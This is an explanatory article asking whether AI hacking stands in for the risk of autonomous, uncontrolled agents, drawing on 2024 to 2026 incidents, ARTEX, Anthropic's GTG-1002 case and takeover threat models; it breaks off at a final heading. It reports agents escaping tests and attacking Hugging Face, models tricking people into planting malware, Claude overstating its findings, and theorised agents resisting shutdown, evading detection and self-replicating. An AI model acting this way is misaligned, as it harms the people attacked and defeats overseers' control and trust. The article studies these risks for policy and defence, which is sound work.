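# AI hacking as a stand-in for the risk of autonomous AI agents

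## What it means to say hacking stands in for autonomous agent risk

Hacking is getting into a computer system, or changing what it does, without the owner's permission. Software has automated parts of it for decades, but until recently a person had to plan each attack and fix whatever went wrong. Since about 2024, AI models, especially large language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have done a growing share of that work. By 2026, governments and AI developers counted AI hacking among the AI dangers that worried them most. Some of them are worried about ordinary crime. Others see AI hacking as an early form of a different danger, an AI system that acts on its own where nobody can stop it. For this second group, hacking *stands in* for the risk of autonomous AI agents, and researchers disagree over whether it should.

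### What hacking consists of, and what an agent adds

A break-in usually has four stages. The attacker looks for a weakness, such as a software bug or an exposed password, and then uses it to get in. The first machine seldom holds what the attacker wants, so the next stage is to move to others on the same network. Finally, the attacker steals, locks or changes something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, describes much the same sequence as a "cyberattack chain". Little of this takes exceptional skill. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in November 2026 that attackers mostly target known weaknesses that owners have not yet repaired, but faster and in greater numbers than before. His comment appears in *먹지도 자지도 않는 해커, 혼자 취약점 찾아 공격하는 AI*, a Korean OhmyNews article on the group's findings.

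All four stages take place on computers, which sets hacking apart from other dangers people associate with AI. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington research centre, contrasts hacking with biological weapons, where a model can give good laboratory advice but someone still has to obtain the materials and do the experiments.

A chatbot can explain a security weakness, but a person has to act on the explanation. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a command line or a browser to take many steps by itself, choosing each step based on the result of the last. An agent can therefore, in principle, carry an attack from one stage to the next without a person directing it, and its operator can run hundreds of agents at once.

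How far this works in practice changed a good deal within a year. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described systems that did single tasks well but whole attacks badly. In a contest organised by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, one system found 77% of the flaws planted in real software, along with some that the organisers had not planted. Over long sequences of steps, though, agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. No one had yet reported a real-world attack carried out by AI from start to finish. Nine months later, according to OhmyNews, Google's analysts reported their first case of a tool that found a weakness and exploited it without a person in between. They had found the tool on an exposed server and inferred its use from its settings and from traces of victims. This is good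 evidence of what its operator built but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

### The terms

*Misuse* is harm that a person intends and uses AI to cause. In mid-2025 a single attacker used Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, against seventeen organisations over about three months and demanded ransoms, some of more than half a million dollars. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026), a blog essay, retells the case from Anthropic's report. The attacker intended to rob these organisations and used the agent to do much of the work.

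*Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. This definition is close to the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Others are much wider. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill's "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system acts contrary to instructions or operates beyond its intended scope, so an agent that oversteps once and is switched off a minute later would qualify. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing hacking with the larger danger because it separates accidents from catastrophes. It also concerns what the paper, following the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls *active*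 loss of control, in which the system itself undermines human control. In *passive* loss of control, people stop exercising oversight, so no hacking is needed.

A *rogue agent* is an AI agent pursuing aims that its developer and operator did not set or approve. It need not have bad intentions, or any intentions in the human sense. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) compares agents to the genies of folklore, which grant wishes exactly as worded. In its example, an agent asked to book a flight might hack the airline's website to get around a restriction, even though the user never asked it to.

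*Self-replication* means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, including its model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The most advanced developers mostly keep their weights secret, so an agent running on one of their models would have to obtain the weights before it could copy itself. An agent running on an open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle, because anyone can download the weights.

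The last distinction matters most. *Capability* is what a system can do if it tries, and *propensity* is how likely it is to try. A locksmith could open every door on his street, but his neighbours don't worry because they know he is unlikely to break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as depending on both, and on whether people deploy the system somewhere with enough access to do damage.

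An evaluation is a test, usually run before release, of what a model can do or tends to do. Most hacking evaluations measure what it can do. Testers put an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems, and instruct it to break into a practice target. Success shows that the agent can break in when told to, but the test doesn't show whether it would do so unprompted unless something goes wrong. One thing that can go wrong is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score by a route that the test's designers did not intend. Despite its name, reward hacking need not involve a break-in.

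### Three claims in one phrase

"Hacking stands in for autonomous agent risk" can mean that a model's score at breaking into practice systems also *measures* how dangerous an agent built on it would be if it escaped human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a joint statement on what safety researchers should work on, comes close to this view when it recommends continuously monitoring models with top-level hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for the risk that they could power fully autonomous agents in cyberspace. Measuring the danger this way would be convenient, because hacking is fairly easy to test, unlike loss of control. But it only works if the scores are reliable, and they can be misleading even about hacking ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a system that placed in the top 3% of a contest for high-school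 students but solved nothing in a professional one.

The phrase can also mean that policymakers discuss rogue agents by talking about hacking. In September 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving agents might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports this warning and also describes a run of computer outages in November 2026. After the outages, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on an unnamed contact's belief that superintelligence might be responsible, though he was himself 98% certain that they were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. An official had raised the possibility of rogue AI in response to computer failures that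 apparently involved neither a hacker nor an agent.

On the remaining reading, hacking skill is a *shared cause* of both dangers, because the ability that helps a criminal rob a company would also help an agent escape its sandbox, seize computers and keep its operators from shutting it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists cyber attacks among "control-undermining capabilities", along with others such as persuasion and the evasion of oversight, and adds that present abilities are still insufficient for a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives hacking less prominence. Its table of seven relevant capabilities, which it presents as incomplete, doesn't include hacking, but the accompanying text mentions it as one way a system might resist attempts to regain control.

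Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false, so evidence for one does not by itself support the others. Suppose that agents get better at hacking and harder to control for the same reason, that they have learned to keep track of long tasks. Hacking scores would then track the danger even if no escaping agent ever hacked anything, much as height tracks vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Or suppose that an agent does need hacking skill to escape, but every new model has plenty of it and the safe models differ from the rest only in propensity. Hacking would then be a real cause of the danger, but the scores would not help distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. As for the topic claim, officials might discuss rogue agents in terms of hacking merely because the first incidents involved hacking and their governments already had agencies for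 it. They could also treat AI hacking as a police matter and never mention rogue agents, whatever the technical facts.

### Who chose the target, and who did the work

Suppose a company that sells dialysis filters to hospitals finds that its order system has been broken into and tampered with. What matters here is whether a person or an agent chose the target, and whether a person or an agent carried out the break-in. An agent "chose" the target if its own steps led to the selection and no person supplied or approved it.

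| | A person did the work | An agent did the work |
|---|---|---|
| **A person chose the target** | A criminal picks the supplier because hospitals cannot wait for filters. He breaks in himself, perhaps with a chatbot to polish the ransom letter, and locks the order system. | The same criminal gives an agent the supplier's name and an objective. The agent finds a way in and locks the order system while he is at dinner. |
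| **An agent chose the target** | A hospital runs an agent with instructions to end late deliveries. The agent singles out the supplier's order system, has no way in, and writes to a clerk there under a colleague's name. The clerk, deceived, makes the change. | The hospital's agent breaks into the order system itself and moves the hospital's order to the front of the queue. |

The upper row is misuse. In the lower row the agent is rogue, and the hospital, which meant no harm, may not know what its agent has done. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* describes an example of the upper right-hand cell, attack tools that need only a target and an objective from the person using them. An example of the lower right-hand cell occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the AI company Hugging Face. Scientific American called the disclosed damage limited. Something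 close to the lower left-hand cell has also occurred. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* recounts how models from Anthropic and OpenAI, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to trick real people into putting malware into a public software project.

Neither row is loss of control in the narrow sense. If the supplier's staff lock the hospital's agent out and the hospital switches it off, any doubt about control is brief. But if a criminal's agent copies itself onto machines he can't reach, the misuse may become loss of control.

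Public counts mostly sort attacks by how much the AI did on its own, not by whether a person chose the target. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger of published reports, had 289 entries by 17 November 2026. AI assisted a person in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. The ledger includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, and it grades 33 entries as merely suspected. A person may have picked the target in all 25 of the autonomous attacks, so they can't be counted as 25 cases of rogue agents. In Google's "fully automated" case, the operators apparently aimed their tool at French media, entertainment and education websites. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico article, contrasts this case with Hugging Face, where the agents also worked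 alone but apparently without a deliberate criminal plan against chosen victims.

### AI hacking from 2024 to late 2026

- **2024:** *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 27 reported attacks with AI involvement, none in which AI did the attack work itself.
- **27 August 2025:** Anthropic publishes its report on the attacker with seventeen victims, as SmarterArticles recounts.
- **November 2025:** An AI developer reports that attackers used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
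- **April 2026:** Anthropic presents Mythos, the model from which Інше ТВ dates politicians' alarm over AI hacking.
- **11–13 July 2026:** OpenAI's agents take over part of Hugging Face's systems, by the dates in OhmyNews.
- **Early August 2026:** The UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclose further escapes from tests on a single day, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*.
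- **11 August 2026:** ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the firms that have disclosed autonomous hacks.
- **October 2026:** Attackers use ARTEX, an AI tool for security testing, to compromise the software supplier ConnectWise, according to an FBI post in Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026).
- **13 November 2026:** The FBI warns that hackers are automating intrusions with ARTEX, by the date in AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*.
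- **Mid-November 2026:** Google reports what it regards as probably the first fully automated cyberattack.
- **December 2026:** Perplexity, an AI search company, blocks an autonomous agent seeking its cloud credentials, while related attacks obtain credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

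## The view that hacking is where misuse and autonomous agents meet

Some researchers give hacking a special place among AI dangers because they think the same skills serve a criminal and an agent that has escaped its operators. This is the shared-cause reading of the phrase. Writers argue for it in different ways, but most of them rely on some or all of these premises:

1. An agent running against its developer's wishes needs machines to run on, money, and access to systems that belong to other people.
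2. On a computer network, an intruder can get machines, money and access by breaking in.
3. Human attackers break in for the same things, so they look for the same skills in a model.
4. Hacking is digital from start to finish, so no laboratory or scarce material stands between a capable agent and the result.
5. A person who sends out an agent to hack can lose control of it.

They conclude that a model which hacks better makes both dangers worse at once, and that misuse can turn into loss of control.

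Suppose the police arrest the criminal from the dialysis supplier example on the same evening he gives the agent the supplier's name. Nobody is directing the agent any more, but the agent itself has not changed. It still has its objective, a few hijacked machines and perhaps some stolen money. To keep going, it needs more machines and money, and it can get them with the skills he chose it for.

### Observation and prediction

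A large model needs powerful computers, which cost money, and human criminals already get both by hacking. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in March 2026, collects examples. Some criminals have used stolen passwords to run AI models at other companies' expense, and North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. None of these cases involves an AI agent gathering money or computing power for itself, so for agents this use of hacking is still a prediction.

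Attackers want AI with hacking skills. The 2025 intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work had roughly thirty targets, and Anthropic judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, which draws on the institute's report. The skills are also improving fast. The article cites the security firm Irregular, which found that the leading models solved almost no expert-level hacking problems until mid-2025 and 60% of them by late autumn.

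A comparison with biology gives the best evidence that there are fewer obstacles to AI hacking than to other dangers. Musheno, in the CSIS essay of August 2026, cites a study in which non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. But when 153 people tried multi-stage work in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they finished it. Musheno adds that developers can most easily improve skills whose results are simple to check, such as coding.

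The premise holds better for the attack than for what follows it. An agent that tried to rent computers or open a bank account would run into identity checks, and the institute's researchers expect it would often need a person's help to pass them. An escaped agent could therefore face obstacles that the criminal who launched it would not.

The claim that a person can lose control of an agent is part observation and part prediction. Stuxnet, a self-spreading attack program aimed at Iranian nuclear facilities, also infected computers in several other countries. Agents have also gone beyond their instructions, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. But neither case was a lasting loss of control, because Stuxnet's makers had given it an expiry date and OpenAI could still stop its agents.

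### From the chess robot to the military agent

The idea that an AI system would seek resources is older than today's models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system with a goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with nearly every goal. His example was a robot built to play chess. He argued that unless its designers took special care, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would resist being turned off even if it had no wish to survive, because it can't win games when it is off.

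Omohundro had no such robot to observe, so he reasoned from the economic theory of rational choice. His argument explains why an agent might break into computers, but it applies only to systems that pursue a goal consistently. Whether today's agents do so is a question about their propensities.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six skills that would give an AI strategic power: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. By hacking, a confined system could escape, take over computing power, steal money and seize infrastructure. This is close to the first two premises, but Bostrom doesn't rank hacking above the other skills. He was also writing about a system far beyond human ability, which would have many options besides breaking into computers.

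Dubber and Lazar (2025), of the Australian National University, argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that accounts of a misaligned superintelligence causing a catastrophe show only that this is conceivable. They say nobody can act on these accounts, because the accounts don't explain how the system would do large-scale damage. They consider instead a weapon that a government might order, an agent that plans and carries out cyber operations entirely by itself.

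Dubber and Lazar first argue that such a weapon is feasible. The defence company Lockheed Martin divides an attack into seven stages, and they find AI tools that can already do the work of every stage except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do inside the target and when. The missing component would direct all the others. With it, a government could type in a goal such as disrupting another country's election, and the agent would choose the target and the moment. They call a reliable version of this component a technical possibility rather than a fact, and they say there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent.

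Dubber and Lazar's inventory includes both research prototypes and cases of spies asking a chatbot for advice, and parts that work separately may fail when combined. They treat combining them as an integration problem that requires no new abilities, but agents were weakest at this as late as February 2026, when they still lost track of long sequences of steps.

The second half of the argument is that losing control of such a weapon would be worse than losing control of an armed robot. A runaway drone stops without fuel, ammunition and repairs. Software can copy itself to machines in many countries, and defenders can't be sure they have stopped it until they have found every copy. Governments would still have reasons to build such weapons. They already threaten one another's power and water supplies. A small state might also want a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates without a human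 order if the state's leaders are dead or cut off.

The dead hand gives Dubber and Lazar's account a reason for people to make an agent hard to stop, which Omohundro's and Bostrom's accounts lack. In Omohundro's story, the robot resists shutdown because its designers were careless. The designers of a dead hand would have to build in that resistance, because a system that an enemy could easily switch off would deter nobody. The agent would then begin as a tool of deliberate harm and already have much of what it needed to keep running if its owner lost control of it.

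Dubber and Lazar reply to the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle by arguing that networks are easier to read than the physical world, because every message follows a published format. WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs of 2017, could not adapt and still did more than $14 billion of damage. The example supports their point about networks, but it also shows that a program can do this much damage without being an agent. WannaCry also contained a switch that let an outsider disable it.

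Another objection is that a model is too big to copy without anyone noticing. Dubber and Lazar point to past cases in which thieves took hundreds of gigabytes from well-funded organisations undetected. But the weights of the most advanced models often run to terabytes, so these examples fit smaller models better. Dubber and Lazar also concede that a model split across distant machines would run slowly, though they expect engineers to solve this within a few years, particularly with government funding.

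### An agent as a tool and as a threat actor

The institute's report examines what the same weapon would have to do every day to stay in operation. It focuses on what Ee and colleagues call a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", a system that can run a whole campaign at the level of a serious criminal group without human supervision. Such a campaign now takes about ten experienced hackers several months and up to $1 million.

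They look at such an agent in two ways. As a *tool*, it carries out the campaigns of the state or gang that deployed it. As a *threat actor*, it continues after its operators have lost the ability to direct, change or stop it. In both roles it relies on some mix of five tactics:

- **Infrastructure:** setting up and maintaining the computers on which it runs.
- **Coordination:** dividing work among many copies and passing instructions between them.
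- **Resources:** obtaining computing power and money.
- **Evasion:** avoiding detection and shutdown.
- **Adaptation:** improving its abilities as defences change.

This list is longer than machines, money and access. An agent on its own needs all five tactics, but one under human direction can leave some of them to its operators, who might set up its computers beforehand and restart it if someone shuts it down.

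Operators have a reason to leave more of the tactics to an agent than they must, because each time a person steps in, investigators get another chance to find out who is behind the attack. A careful criminal or spy agency may therefore prefer an agent that needs no help, and such an agent is also the hardest to regain control of if something goes wrong. The researchers make a similar point in Just Security, writing that systems built to defeat an adversary's defences would be the most likely to be able to resist being switched off. So misuse creates demand for agents that can work without people, which is a stronger link between the two dangers than a shared list of skills.

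Ee and colleagues describe several ways in which an operator could lose control of such an agent. It might depart from its instructions. For example, an agent sent against a foreign military network might spread into civilian systems and shut down hospitals. An enemy might seize the agent's command channel and turn it against its owner, even if the agent has no rogue aims. Or many agents, each working as designed, might trigger one another, as automated trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

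An agent that escaped its developer's control would not necessarily become a lasting threat, and the report is more cautious on this point than Dubber and Lazar. Early agents might fail to cover their own costs and die out before doing much damage. To last, a rogue agent would have to keep its aims over time, resist its developer's attempts to regain control, and have no working off switch. Even then, the police and cloud companies might keep its numbers down, as they do with cybercriminals. The researchers call this outcome the "roaches of the internet". Their more alarming scenarios require something more, such as a new training method that lets a rogue agent improve itself cheaply, or a corrupt government that shelters its computers in exchange for money. They call these scenarios highly speculative, but think governments should prepare for them because a struggling agent might become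 hard to shut down with little warning.

### The estimate of 2028 to 2030

The report is also the only one of these works to calculate a date. It uses time horizons, which measure the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. Its rough threshold for a fully autonomous hacking agent is a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person a month, or about 192 working hours. It then calculates how many times a model's horizon must double to reach that threshold. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model with a software horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes, would need log₂(192 ÷ 6.57), or about 4.9 doublings.

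The report does the calculation twice, once with software tasks measured by METR, a research group that tests AI agents, and once with hacking tasks measured by the UK's AI Security Institute. The last row, which is not in the report, repeats the calculation with a doubling time of four months.

| | Software tasks | Hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 6 h 34 min (December 2025) | 1 h 20 min (about mid-2025) |
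| Doubling time assumed | about 7 months | about 8 months |
| Doublings needed | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Threshold reached | late 2028 | spring 2030 |
| With a four-month doubling time | summer 2027 | late 2027 |

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter than the ones the report assumed. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's software time horizon, measured at 80% success, at 4.2 months. Musheno reports in the CSIS essay that the institute found the length of hacking tasks AI can complete had been doubling every few months. If that pace lasts, the estimate of 2028 to 2030 is too late.

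Other assumptions give a later date. Some steps in a break-in allow only one attempt, and a 50% success rate is poor for those steps. At 80%, GPT-5.2's horizon falls to 55 minutes, which puts the threshold nearly eight doublings away, or mid-2030 at seven months per doubling. If a real campaign needed tasks of six months rather than one, the report's own dates would move to between 2030 and early 2032. The tests also leave out abilities an agent in the field would need, such as staying hidden for a long time and coordinating with other agents, and the slowest of these to develop would set the date. But an attacker can easily repeat many steps until one attempt works, so an unreliable agent may already be useful.

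The calculation estimates the first year in which someone could build such an agent. The year in which one escapes also depends on who builds it, what they connect it to and how it tends to behave.

### Convergence and the botnet warning

By August 2026, the argument could draw on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as well as on forecasts and old computer worms. In the CSIS essay, Musheno uses the incident to explain how the risks of misuse and misalignment can meet. A model that is not misaligned can still be dangerous if it obeys a criminal, while some misaligned behavior, such as breaking a trivial rule, is not dangerous. Musheno says the risks "converge" when an autonomous model does significant parts of a harmful task in pursuit of goals that its operators did not intend.

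Musheno pictures an actor's resources as a ladder and the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible as a gate. Everyone starts with some rungs, and AI can add others. The picture is useful because it applies to both people and AI agents. A gang may have money and contacts but too few skilled hackers, while an escaped agent may have the skill but no money or machines. A better model directly supplies the hacking skill the gang lacks, but it helps the agent only if the agent can get the other resources it needs by hacking.

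The Hugging Face incident is a real case of convergence in Musheno's sense because it combined hacking skill with misalignment. It illustrates only part of the argument, though, because no criminal sent the agents out, so it was not a case of someone losing control of agents they were misusing. Musheno also uses the term "loss of control" broadly.

Dario Amodei went further a few weeks later in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which connects autonomy with hacking in its botnet warning. The essay also names the dangers separately. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes a list in which losing control of AI systems appears beside "misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism". In June 2026, Amodei had described the dangers as separate steps, with cyber risks already present, biological risks perhaps soon to follow and serious risks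 from AI autonomy maybe not far behind.

The agents at Hugging Face attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and the damage was small. In the passages that Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* reproduces, Amodei argues that a swarm with the same degree of misalignment but greater capabilities could do catastrophic damage. He bases his botnet warning on this comparison. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm could be able to hijack the whole internet, and he puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

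Amodei adds urgency and a figure for the damage, and his claim can be partly tested. He published the essay on 12 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), so the period runs from March to September 2027. But he is talking about what a swarm could do, not predicting that one will do it, so if none has done it by then, that will not show that he was wrong about the capability. The published passages also don't explain how a swarm would get from dozens of Hugging Face servers to the whole internet.

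Security specialists quoted in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, assessed the warning differently. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel says persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, since they would only have to compromise a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considers a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. The two opinions are compatible, since the damage Madduluri describes doesn't require control of the whole internet. Dhamani herself says the more useful question is what "take over" would mean in practice.

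Sabin also points out that for a hacking test, OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Amodei's comparison assumes that a future swarm would be just as unrestrained. That could happen if a developer ran another such test badly or if someone used an open-weight model, but it doesn't follow from greater capability.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, points out a difficulty for the argument's first two premises. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, because its hijacked devices do simple work. A swarm of agents needs models and computing power. If it uses a commercial model, the company that provides the model can see what the swarm is doing and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the computers. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

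Holders of the convergence view would answer that a swarm able to hack can steal its computing power, though not from the home cameras and routers that make up ordinary botnets, which cannot run a large model. Ee and colleagues estimate that a first setup for one of the agents they describe would take tens to hundreds of top-end AI chips. The swarm would have to break into data centres, whose owners notice sudden jumps in use, or have a few well-equipped agents direct many simple programs on ordinary devices. In the second case, defenders could go after the few machines that run the model, unless the agents had already copied themselves elsewhere.

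## The view that the danger is human attackers with better tools

AI hacking can be a serious problem even if no agent escapes human control. Criminals and spies broke into computers long before language models existed, and some security specialists think AI matters mainly because it gives these people faster and cheaper help. On this view, the agent is a tool even when it does nearly all the work, because people decide to attack, choose the victims and keep the money or secrets.

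This view has more precedent than the argument that misuse and rogue agents converge, and it gives governments a familiar response. South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with an AI tool, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Police can question a gang, seize its money and put its members on trial, which may deter other gangs, but these measures don't work on software.

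### The espionage campaign of 2025

The case both sides cite most is a 2025 spying operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected the operation on its own service in mid-September and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which labels the group GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

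The group had built a system that split each intrusion into small jobs for copies of Claude Code, after lying to the model about who was asking. Anthropic credits Claude with 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but people made the main decisions. They picked the targets, approved moving from finding a weakness to using it, allowed Claude to go further with stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and giving approval.

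The percentage is a rough estimate that Anthropic inferred from the volume, speed and pattern of requests. These peaked at several per second, too fast for a person at a keyboard, which is good evidence that software ran the tactical steps. But Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, so it could not observe the time the group spent building its system or checking results elsewhere. The checking may have taken considerable time, because Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

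Some outside researchers doubted the account. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers had invented nothing new. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let defenders check the account or look for the same group on their own networks.

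The missing traces are a real weakness, since almost everything known about GTG-1002 comes from one company with a commercial interest in how capable its model looks. Beaumont's point is a weaker objection to worrying about human attackers, because Anthropic agrees that the group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools. The worry is that AI let the group use those tools on many targets at once.

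### How much an agent can do alone

Anthropic called Claude's false reports an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found in February that agents were still bad at carrying out whole attacks.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute soon made part of that finding outdated. In April 2026 the institute reported that it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a *cyber range*, a network built for practice attacks. The exercise simulates the takeover of a company network in 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

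The practice network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company might have caught the agent. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested models' hacking abilities, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that models can now do all the stages of an attack, though not stealthily. Two years earlier, he said, they could do perhaps half of the first stage.

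Like most hacking evaluations, the exercise tested what the model could do, not what it was inclined to do, so it mainly shows how much such a model could help a criminal. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argues that the latest models continue a long trend and that this kind of progress is fairly predictable. It cites a largely accurate forecast, made by researchers in early 2025, that the top score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. If hacking ability follows a similar path, defenders will have some warning of what attackers will be able to do next.

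### Attack software that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own system for directing agents. In a later analysis of people who misuse its models, Anthropic gave the group's campaign the maximum risk score of 100 and predicted that such systems would increasingly set the most dangerous users apart. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 put a system of this kind online for free.

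The program, ARTEX, is meant for testing the security of systems with their owners' permission. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained* (2026), an operator enters a target and an objective, and ARTEX divides the work among several agents while the operator watches and steps in if necessary. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to one.

The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care and other sectors. Some intrusions had gone "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours", according to the alert, which is quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The alert also said that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. ARTEX makes a lot of noise on a network,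 but it works so fast that defenders have little time to react to the alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

The FBI's explanation of its warning closely fits the human-attacker view. According to TRT Haber's *FBI*, a Turkish news report, the bureau wanted Americans to protect themselves against criminals and state actors who use AI to apply known techniques at machine speed. An FBI official also saw no apparent link between ARTEX and that month's computer outages, which had prompted talk of a rogue superintelligence.

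News reports about the alert differ on the scale of the attack on the software supplier ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine reports "access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that this number counts attempted sign-ins. iAfrica reports that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised systems. The FBI also cited the theft of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

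Most attempts with ARTEX seem to fail. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, aimed it at more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight, and that the security company CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them. But a low success rate does little to discourage attackers when attempts are cheap. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that another security company, Check Point, found agents running large campaigns with little human input for a few hundred dollars. Those agents still failed often and reported successes that had not happened, as Claude had for GTG-1002.

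People remained in charge throughout these campaigns. Vapor Panda's operator gave ARTEX its instructions in Mandarin, and Google's Rohit Nambiar told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. In mid-November, Google reported a tool that exploited a weakness without human intervention. That may be an exception, but even there the operators apparently chose the victims.

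Investigators are less sure who is behind the most sensitive break-ins. According to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, the New York Times reported in early December that US officials increasingly suspected China-affiliated hackers of using ARTEX against an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department. US agencies had not confirmed this, and China denied it.

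If the FBI's remark about minimal expertise is right, ARTEX adds to the number of people who can carry out serious attacks. Security researchers disagree about whether it is. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied how attackers use AI and concluded that the attackers' skill largely determines how much it helps them. Unit 42, a similar group at Palo Alto Networks, followed an attacker whose agent surveyed targets and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work.

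Both findings could be true at different levels of difficulty. A beginner with ARTEX may now get into a neglected supplier portal, the sort of system the FBI says the program is particularly good at attacking, while breaking into a well-defended bank still takes someone who knows what to do when the agents get stuck. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) found that criminals were growing more comfortable adding AI to their existing methods than trying to automate an attack from scratch, which favours people who already have such methods.

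### Why the predicted catastrophe did not arrive

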